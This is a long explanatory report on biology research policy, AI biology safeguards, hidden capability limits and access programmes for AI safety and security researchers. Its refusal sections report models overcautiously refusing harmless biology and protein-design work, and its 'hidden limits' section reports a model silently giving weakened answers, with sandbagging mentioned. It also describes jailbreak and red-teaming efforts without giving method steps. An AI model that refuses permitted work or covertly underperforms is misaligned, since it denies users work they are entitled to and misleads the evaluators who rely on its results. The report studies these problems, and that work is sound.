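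Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, isn't satisfied with the policy either. He told Huxiu's source that it leaves so much uncertain that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly.

Supporters see its breadth as an advantage. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) notes that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while this one considers what an experiment might lead to. A list can't include an organism that nobody has made yet. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist writing for a group that campaigns against such experiments, welcomes case-by-case review for this reason in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Kawaoka's and Fouchier's, and any recreation of the 1918 flu virus.

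If he is right, the policy deals directly with the experiments that started the dispute. But officials could have banned those with a much narrower rule, and the research most likely to be harmed by mistake is ordinary related work on tuberculosis, antibodies and drug resistance. The ban still depends on federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law.

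The 40 projects were still suspended when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says they will stay paused until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October 2026 for the body and 17 November for the guidance to institutions. A summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, mentions neither. Even if both arrived on time, a project whose review then took the full 90 days would wait until mid-February 2027. That is about 20 months after NIH's June 2025 notice, compared with the two months the MERS researchers waited.

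## Biology safeguards in AI models

Select agent rules and funding bans control what scientists may do in a laboratory, while AI developers' safeguards restrict the advice they can get before they start work. The safeguards affect far more people, because anyone who asks a model about an infection or a protein may get a refusal.

### Ways to withhold biological help

Developers use refusals, classifiers and fallbacks in biology as they do in cybersecurity. With specialised biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, developers can also leave dangerous material, such as data on viruses that infect people, out of the training data. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recommends excluding such material from the training data of general-purpose models too, but only for a very narrow set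 of topics that could lead to a catastrophe.

Leaving data out of a model's training is more robust than relying on refusals, because a jailbreak can't retrieve what the model never learned. But while a developer can switch off a classifier for a vaccine laboratory it trusts, a model trained without the data is as limited for that laboratory as for an attacker. Someone who has the missing data may be able to add it to an open-weight model through further training.

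### What Fable 5 blocked

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries. A classifier sent them to Opus 4.8 instead, and by August to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It also argues that beneficial and harmful biology research often begin with the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

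In June an anonymous biologist complained in a guest post, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, that safeguards like Fable's would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic's later changes suggest the complaint was fair. On 7 August the company said users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or biology they are studying. It had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

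Anthropic gives no other before-and-after figure. It doesn't say how many biology requests fell back before or after the change, or what share of harmful requests each version of the classifier caught. It says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection.

The 85% average is also a poor measure of how much the update helped professional biologists. Suppose that 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch came from virology, toxicology and molecular design, and that the update left all 10 in place. Removing 85 of the other 90 would still produce an 85% reduction. Something like this probably happened, because Fable still hands over requests in those three fields, and Anthropic says the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The update mainly helped patients, students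 and clinicians. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards.

Anthropic defends the broad launch classifier by saying that it would otherwise have had to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months while it built a better one. Biologists would have had to use Opus in either case, so by that comparison the launch left them no worse off. If Fable had launched with the August classifier, ordinary users with health questions would have had its help for about 40 more days, not counting the 18 days when the export order had shut it down.

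### Refusals of legitimate biology

There appears to be no independent count of Fable's refusals in biology, but researchers have tested many other models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same kinds of protein-design task at three levels of risk. At the lowest level, the target was a human protein with no known security concern. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models 144 harmless questions, some about ordinary biology and others seeking basic or widely known information about risky subjects such as bioweapons.

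| Model | Harmless biology questions refused (Marshall and colleagues) | Harmless protein-design tasks refused (Weidener and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to about 2% | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Up to about 2% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Up to about 2% | 91.5% |

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless general questions, which suggests that false positives on such questions are rare outside Anthropic's models. They can be much more common in specialist work. GPT-5.5 answered nearly every general question but refused more than half of the protein-design tasks. Kimi K2.6's results on the two tests differ so much that caution alone may not explain the gap, and the two teams may have accessed the model in different ways.

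Stricter safeguards didn't always block more high-risk requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless design tasks and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%, but both refused all of the highest-risk tasks. The test showed no benefit from the extra refusals, though they might stop disguised requests, which it didn't include. Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0% of the harmless tasks and 81.7% of the highest-risk ones. A model that refuses all of the highest-risk tasks isn't necessarily better, because even those had plausible research purposes, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin.

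*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer jobs. The study used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard in an attached file or dataset. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. In one routine task, agents were asked for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom. In a hazardous one, they were asked how to produce an unnamed protein, and only analysing the attached file would reveal that it was toxic.

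This shows that the filters respond mainly to wording, not that models help attackers more readily than scientists. Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine ones were full of words like "pathogen", so the routine tasks were more likely to be refused. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model processed the biology. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

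Wintermute and colleagues hope that models will do better if they can reason about the biology, but their evidence is thin. When they asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each task was acceptable, the share of routine tasks that the model itself rejected rose to 20%. The share of hazardous tasks that GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected rose only from 13% to between 14.5% and 19.6%. These figures are very uncertain because the filters had already blocked so many tasks, but so far the extra reasoning seems to have added more false positives than correct rejections.

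Better filters look more promising. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a filter built for biology blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins, while a general safety model blocked 11.3%. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of dangerous prompts, up from 45.5% weeks earlier. The share of harmless questions it answered had changed by no more than about two percentage points. So developers could probably avoid some of the false positives without helping attackers.

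Both the protein-design study and the agent study come from companies that may benefit if models do more biology. Wintermute and colleagues also keep nearly all their tasks private for security reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks described as routine really are.

### Inconvenience and lost capability

A patient who asks Fable about her blood test and gets an answer from Opus instead loses very little. Biologists may lose more, because they increasingly use a model to run a chain of other programs that predict a protein's shape, design a new protein and simulate how it behaves. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step stops the whole chain.

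But she can restart it with another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 each refused fewer than 4% of the harmless design tasks, so for that kind of work a refusal mostly just delays her while she switches. She loses a capability only when the blocked model can do something that no available model can. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so such cases probably exist. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists in August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models, apart from the first participants in a verified-access programme. Opus models may refuse them too. Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless design tasks, though nobody appears to have published the same test on Opus 5.

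In cybersecurity, Hugging Face has documented a case with a log, a date and a list of models that refused. No vaccine, diagnostics or biosecurity researcher appears to have published a comparable account of an AI refusal stopping a project. Such losses may be rare or hard to see. Hugging Face knew within hours that it couldn't read its log, but a vaccine scientist who has never used Fable for her research can't know what it would have found.

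### What AI added for 153 novices

These refusals are worth accepting only if AI would otherwise help somebody do serious harm. The best experiment on this, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only. For eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked without instruction on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy.

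Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. They struggled most with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

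Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, so they later combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced success by about a quarter, had no effect or more than doubled it. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

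The result still gives reason to doubt written tests as a measure of the danger. Weidener and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers that test substantially more informative about real-world risk than two other common ones, because it tests practical know-how. Yet the novices in the trial had o3, and it didn't clearly help them finish. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer that an expert can spot and follow up with a better question.

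The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the difference between the groups is roughly the most help that a perfect classifier could have denied these novices. That difference was small or nil, which suggests that classifiers on mid-2025 models did little to stop beginners in the laboratory, at least over eight weeks. But the trial supplied a laboratory and most of the materials, so it couldn't test whether AI helps people obtain them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving.

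### Well-resourced actors

Anthropic's main worry in 2026 is about more capable people. Its first danger level, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The second, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Fable 5 is the same model, so its biology classifier is the main safeguard that keeps this help from the public.

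This judgement doesn't contradict the trial, which studied different users and models about a year older. But the judgement is much weaker evidence than the trial, because nobody has run a comparable trial with skilled people and a 2026 model, and because Anthropic, which made the judgement, also sells the model. Anthropic does at least have a commercial reason to understate the danger, since its safeguards drive away paying biologists.

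If Anthropic is right, the people who would gain most from an unrestricted model are also the best at getting around restrictions. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Those states employ their own scientists and could get accounts under false names or through resellers, as the banned virology platform did.

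Closing accounts involves the same guesswork about intent as refusing requests. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The word "possible" in the Tom's Guide headline *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* is apt because the scientists' intentions aren't known, and some may have been doing legitimate work.

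Using an open-weight model is another way to get around safeguards. Marshall and colleagues also wrote 398 prompts that they think models should refuse to answer for the general public. The strictest Claude model refused 96.4% of them, while every open-weight model refused fewer than half. The least restrictive model in the study answered 95%, so a user would gain little from trying several. For this kind of information, strict safeguards on one company's models stop only people who don't try other companies' models.

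But Marshall and colleagues checked only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would work in a laboratory. An open-weight model that answers every question badly is a poor substitute for Fable. Anthropic claims that Fable could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, the classifier withholds those capabilities until other models catch up, and it is uncertain how long that will take. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that the most advanced models' scores on biological tasks keep rising even when refusals count as failures, and that open-weight models are improving too.

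### Patches and vaccines

A software company can often fix a known flaw within days. Many customers take months to install the fix, and nobody can recall stolen data, but a hospital can usually restore its computers from backups. Vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes. Scientists published the genome of the covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December, which was exceptionally fast. By then the virus had killed more than a million people, a loss no vaccine could reverse, and most of the world still had to wait for doses.

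If a classifier stops one in five fraudsters and the other four still commit fraud, it has prevented a fifth of the harm. In biology, a single successful attacker could cause nearly all the harm, so stopping one in five may justify refusing a great many legitimate requests, provided the attacker who was stopped couldn't have got the same help elsewhere.

But physical obstacles reduce the value of biology safeguards. A hacker can run a model's code immediately and try again if it fails. Someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may fail for reasons that no model can fix, as most of the novices did. They may also have to get past a company that screens DNA orders. Wintermute and colleagues similarly describe refusals as one layer of protection among several.

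The value of biology safeguards depends heavily on how much they reduce the chance of a pandemic, as some invented numbers show. Suppose they reduce the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people by one in a million. They would then save ten lives a year on average, and a short delay to one important drug could cause more deaths than that. If the reduction is one in ten thousand, they would save a thousand lives a year, which would outweigh a great deal of frustration among biologists. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The Hong trial suggests the lower one for beginners using 2025 models, while Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5 suggests a higher one for skilled groups using newer models.

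The slow repair is also a reason not to block some of the people who are blocked now. Virology and molecular design are among the fields that produce vaccines and treatments, and Fable does not help with either. If a model could shorten vaccine development by a month, keeping it from vaccine scientists would prolong the delay that makes a biological attack so dangerous. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a much stronger reason to block an anonymous user than to block a laboratory whose staff and purpose the developer can check.

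## Restrictions on AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers test whether models will assist an attack, whether their safeguards hold and whether they deceive their users. Much of this work requires doing things that developers' usage rules forbid. A researcher testing whether a particular model is dangerous can't switch to another company's model after a refusal, as a vaccine scientist can.

### Research that looks like misuse

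Safety researchers who want to know whether a model will explain how to grow plague bacteria have to ask it. They also have to ask in disguised forms, because a model that refuses the plain question may still answer a jailbreak. If a disguise works, they have to repeat it many times to measure how reliable it is. This testing is called red-teaming, and to the developer, a red-teamer's account looks much like that of an attacker perfecting a jailbreak.

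Other safety researchers train or modify models. They might train a small model to hide a goal and check whether a detection method exposes it. Researchers can do this with open-weight models, but they increasingly want a hosted model's help with the code. A commercial rival would need some of the same code, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

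When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in its safety documentation a new restriction on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. It gave as examples building systems for a model's initial training, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves it.

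In cybersecurity and biology, Fable notified users when it passed a request to Opus 4.8. Here it would give a weaker answer itself, without notifying the user. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and giving the model a little extra training that changes few of its parameters.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives the traffic figure as 0.05% and credits Fortune. The higher figure is probably a mistake, because Fortune's own report, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), gives 0.03%, as does the wording Willison quotes.

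A few users could bear a heavy burden under either figure. If all the affected requests came from those 0.1% of organisations, and they sent average amounts of traffic, the limits would have weakened more than 30% of the answers they received. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI models tend to be heavy users.

The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company worries about speeding up other developers who build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. According to the card, Anthropic's terms already prohibited such use, but restricting the model's answers avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". After the launch, Anthropic put more weight on foreign adversaries, telling Fortune that the limits stop them from using Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez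 (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

The restriction doesn't fully match this reasoning. The stated danger is a developer with poor safeguards, but the restriction depends on what a request is about, so it applies equally to a careful university laboratory and a reckless company. The restriction also protects Anthropic's lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company may have had both motives and considers both legitimate.

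Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the limits. If users can see when a safeguard triggers, they can reword a request until it gets through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Hiding the limits made them less leaky, but it also meant that honest users weren't told when the limits applied to them.

### The reversal

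Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". He found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used the same method for AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

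Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself. He said Anthropic was still using its best model to build the next one while denying that help to others, so the most advanced AI would keep improving and the gap would widen. He argued that the leading company should instead give up this use while everyone else keeps access. That would slow the leader, but it would also help the developers Anthropic fears most. The disagreement is therefore about whether one company with a wide lead is safer than several at the same level, which evidence about refusals can't settle.

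On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and customers using the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for "not getting the balance right". He welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

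WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic expected visible limits to catch more harmless requests than hidden ones. Mowshowitz still thinks visible limits are better. He argues that visible downgrades would disrupt less work than hidden ones even if they happened ten times as often, because under hidden limits anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage.

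The case for visible restrictions is even stronger for safety researchers. An evaluator might test how well Fable can speed up AI research, which is one of the dangers Anthropic worries about. Hidden limits would lower the model's score on those tasks, and she might report that it is safer than it is. Some researchers also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. They couldn't tell whether the model had chosen to underperform or the developer had made it do so through hidden limits. A visible block would at least leave an obvious gap in the results.

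### Whether the limits stopped safety work

Nobody appears to have documented a safety project that the development limits blocked. The hidden version had little time to do damage because the export order soon took Fable offline. But a researcher who received a weakened answer during that time might never have known it was weakened.

Anthropic tested whether its models would help with safety research by asking them for code with a clear AI safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier Claude model the company had tested, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5. This is some evidence that Fable didn't refuse safety work in general. However, the test counted refusals, so it could have missed answers that a hidden safeguard had weakened. It also used single requests whose purpose was obvious, while real projects are often harder to classify. *Thoughts on Claude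 Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the border between frontier development and much technical safety research is unclear. For example, developing a method to train models to be honest is both safety research and work on model training.

Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect told WIRED that hidden limits could have hindered the outside firms that test models for safety and reliability. The clearest evidence of interference with outside testing concerns Fable's visible safeguards, mostly those for biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what happened to four groups of independent testers:

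| Tester or test | What interfered |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks |
| Vals AI | Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable refused about 35% of the tasks |
| ARC Prize Foundation | It declined to run its private test because Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days |

These groups mainly measure ability, but safety evaluators depend on the same measurements. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable at 93.18% when Opus answered the questions that Fable refused, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures Fable's own ability. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search for it.

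The retention rule creates a different problem for private tests, which lose their value if the questions leak into a model's training data. A careful tester may therefore refuse to hand the questions over. Anthropic reasonably keeps the data to look for misuse that only a series of requests would reveal, but the rule kept out a tester that nobody suspected of misuse.

Selected outsiders tested the safeguards before launch. According to Mowshowitz, the UK's AI Security Institute took a few hours to get a harmful answer to a single cyber request and two days to extend the method to longer tasks. Participants in a private contest made about 2,000 attempts on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions of its models that haven't been trained to refuse. So the company didn't prevent safety research on its models, but the researchers it invited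 could do much more of it than others could.

### Account closures and legal risk

Outside researchers had complained about developers' rules long before Fable. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action if researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would stop companies from closing accounts for such research.

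Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Meta and Anthropic had reserved "sole discretion" to decide what counted as good faith, and the most important condition in their proposal was that companies give up that discretion. Otherwise, a company could deny protection to a researcher who embarrassed it by deciding that she had acted in bad faith.

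Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary of the proposal, says that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending people who report flaws. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, say more cautiously that companies implicitly threaten bans. Nobody appears to have counted the suspensions, and a count would miss researchers who avoided a sensitive subject for fear of losing access.

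US copyright law adds another risk, because it restricts breaking the technical locks on software. The government considers exemptions every three years and had already granted one for security research. In October 2024, on the Copyright Office's advice, it declined to add one for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Office agreed that the research was important, but concluded that an exemption wouldn't remove the obstacles, because they came from companies' control over their own platforms. The decision didn't make red-teaming illegal, but it left researchers with no guarantee that copyright law allowed their work. It also supported Longpre and colleagues' view that the companies themselves had to change.

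Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not bringing hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close her account. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI.

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith research as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the statement was meant to extend the protections of traditional security research to AI.

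This is progress on the first of the two promises, though HackerOne sells testing programmes and benefits when more companies run them. The statement binds only companies that adopt it, and it isn't clear how many leading AI developers have. A promise not to sue also doesn't by itself stop an automated system from closing a researcher's account. Developers have expanded their bounties and contests since 2024, but they don't appear to have created an industry-wide version of the technical safe harbour.

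### One account or thousands

Enforcing rules by closing accounts seems to burden honest researchers more than determined rivals. An academic usually has one account, in her own name. If the developer closes it, she loses all her access, and she could lose her job for opening another under a false name. Rivals who copy models have used thousands of fraudulent accounts. An operator with 20,000 accounts loses only 0.5% of them if the developer closes 100. Mowshowitz calls terms of service and bans on individual accounts "almost useless" against foreign adversaries.

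That is also an argument for restricting what the model answers, since a classifier screens every account. Such restrictions can work against rivals too, as they did when Z.ai's staff gave up copying Fable's cyber skills. But a rival with thousands of accounts can lose some of them while testing where a visible classifier's limits are, whereas a safety researcher who runs the same tests from her only account risks losing it. Nobody has published figures on how far Fable's development limits slowed any rival, so it isn't possible to compare their benefit with the burden on researchers.

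Developers can reply that good faith is easy to claim. The state hackers who used Claude in 2025 said they were security testers, and a company copying a model could say it was studying safety. This is a serious objection to a technical safe harbour, because a developer that waits for proof of bad faith may leave an attacker's account open for weeks. It is a weaker objection to a legal safe harbour. An attacker gains little from a promise not to sue people who report what they find, and courts and companies can judge good faith afterwards from what the researcher did, including whether she reported the flaw promptly and how she handled any dangerous output.

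Developers can also point out that invited testing and bounties already give researchers a lawful route. The AI Security Institute has found real weaknesses this way, and developers can give testers access that would be reckless to offer the public. But the developer usually decides whom to invite, which model they test and what counts as a flaw. A bounty for universal jailbreaks, for example, doesn't pay anyone to find out whether a model misleads its users. A company can also leave out the researchers most likely to criticise it, who most need protection when they test its models uninvited.

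## Verified access and who is left out

AI developers let invited testers do safety research that an uninvited researcher could lose her account for doing. Verified access offers security professionals a similar exemption. The hospital analyst and the man who bought the script still send identical requests, but her employer can vouch for her, so the developer can answer her and still refuse him if its check works.

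### The programmes in December 2026

OpenAI's programme began as a small pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. TestingCatalog reported that the company started extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April 2026. By June, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved users got fewer refusals from GPT-5.5 for most defensive work, and some could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for penetration testing. In August, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the programme was by then part of the company's Daybreak security products and had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

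Anthropic started with far fewer users, with about 50 participants in Project Glasswing in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries in June but declined to name them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says they included power, water and healthcare companies, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

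Anthropic ran a separate Cyber Verification Program that loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it split the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Glasswing's members are moving into the top tier. Six months after about 50 organisations got the first Mythos model, an individual with a passport and a paid account could apply to use its successor, though under tighter safeguards than a penetration-testing company.

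The table combines the current rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and from OpenAI.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration, secure login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Also staff background checks and proof of testing work |
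| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Identity or business checks, and for individuals a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Review of the organisation and its planned use |

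Defense Access covers the kind of work that Anthropic's models refused for Hugging Face in July. Defenders would need to have it before an attack, because Anthropic aims to decide applications in two days and the agent was inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand is delaying reviews. Specialized Access has no target, and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak doesn't give one for either of its tiers.

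Approval reduces refusals, but both companies warn that safeguards may still block permitted work. An approved OpenAI customer must also switch Daybreak on for each request or project, because it is off by default. An analyst who forgets to do this during an incident will get the same refusals as anyone else.

Members give up some privacy in return. Anthropic keeps their data by default so that it can look for misuse, and people may review what its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can stay exempt. Others may eventually be able to store the data in cloud systems they control through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but that product still wasn't generally available at the start of December. A hospital with a log containing patient records and live passwords may therefore decide not to use the programme even if it qualifies.

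It's hard to tell how many defenders these programmes reach. Fernholz reported in November, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, that OpenAI put participation in Daybreak in the "thousands", which is no more precise than its April plan. Anthropic's rules give no membership figure for the Cyber Verification Program. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects or which countries they come from.

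### A bank, a freelancer and a university laboratory

Imagine that a large US bank, an independent vulnerability researcher and a university laboratory in a lower-income country all apply this month.

The bank should have little trouble qualifying. Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access to prove they have a security programme, and accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, which a listed US company has to write anyway. The bank also has to name its testing team, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and show that its testers have recognised certificates or other evidence of skill. It must run background checks, control the devices its testers use and restrict their outgoing network connections. Large banks already do much of this. Bank of America, BNY and Citi were among the early members of OpenAI's programme, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands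 cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

The bank might also want Specialized Access, since Anthropic gives interbank transfer systems as an example of what that tier is for. To qualify, the bank would also have to list the tests it can't do with Red Team Access, and the US government would take part in the review.

The independent researcher can join the lower tiers quickly. Anthropic asks her for a photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of her work. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key. She can then analyse malware and confirm flaws, but neither company lets her apply for the higher tier, however skilled she is. Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. OpenAI's rule also limits her access to its best models, because Daybreak Blue doesn't by itself loosen the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra or the newer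 GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models.

The case of Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up and a security hobbyist, shows what an outsider can do with the lower tier. Fernholz reports that Justicz joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a bug and asked for others at least as bad. Two hours later, the model had found a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it. He also complained that OpenAI had recently made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws.

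The university laboratory studies malware that steals from customers of local banks. It can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, and Defense Access doesn't require certificates or an annual report. But Anthropic could still refuse it for reasons unrelated to its work. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the grounds for refusal, which include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the organisation to hand over access. These risks are real, because a government that wants a restricted model could order a university to share its account. But if Anthropic refuses for that reason, the laboratory can't fix the problem by improving its security.

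OpenAI says that Daybreak isn't available in every region. A laboratory outside the regions it covers can't get access, whatever evidence it offers. OpenAI also says that its general identity check for developers, which isn't specific to Daybreak, accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories.

Cost may limit access as much as the rules do. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploitable flaws, which could be a large part of a small laboratory's yearly budget. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access. A public university might fall into one of these groups, but applying guarantees neither money nor access.

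### Rejections without a reason

The companies' rules exclude some people outright. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers, and Daybreak isn't available in some regions. The companies may also wrongly reject people who meet the rules, but the only evidence is a few complaints on OpenAI's user forum.

One complaint, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, comes from someone who says he works in security for a very large company and wanted access for research unconnected with his job. Anthropic verified him at once. OpenAI's identity check also succeeded, but the company then told him that he was ineligible or that it couldn't verify him. He suspected a bug, but OpenAI's support staff couldn't escalate his case. The two companies' decisions may not be comparable, since he may have described different work to each.

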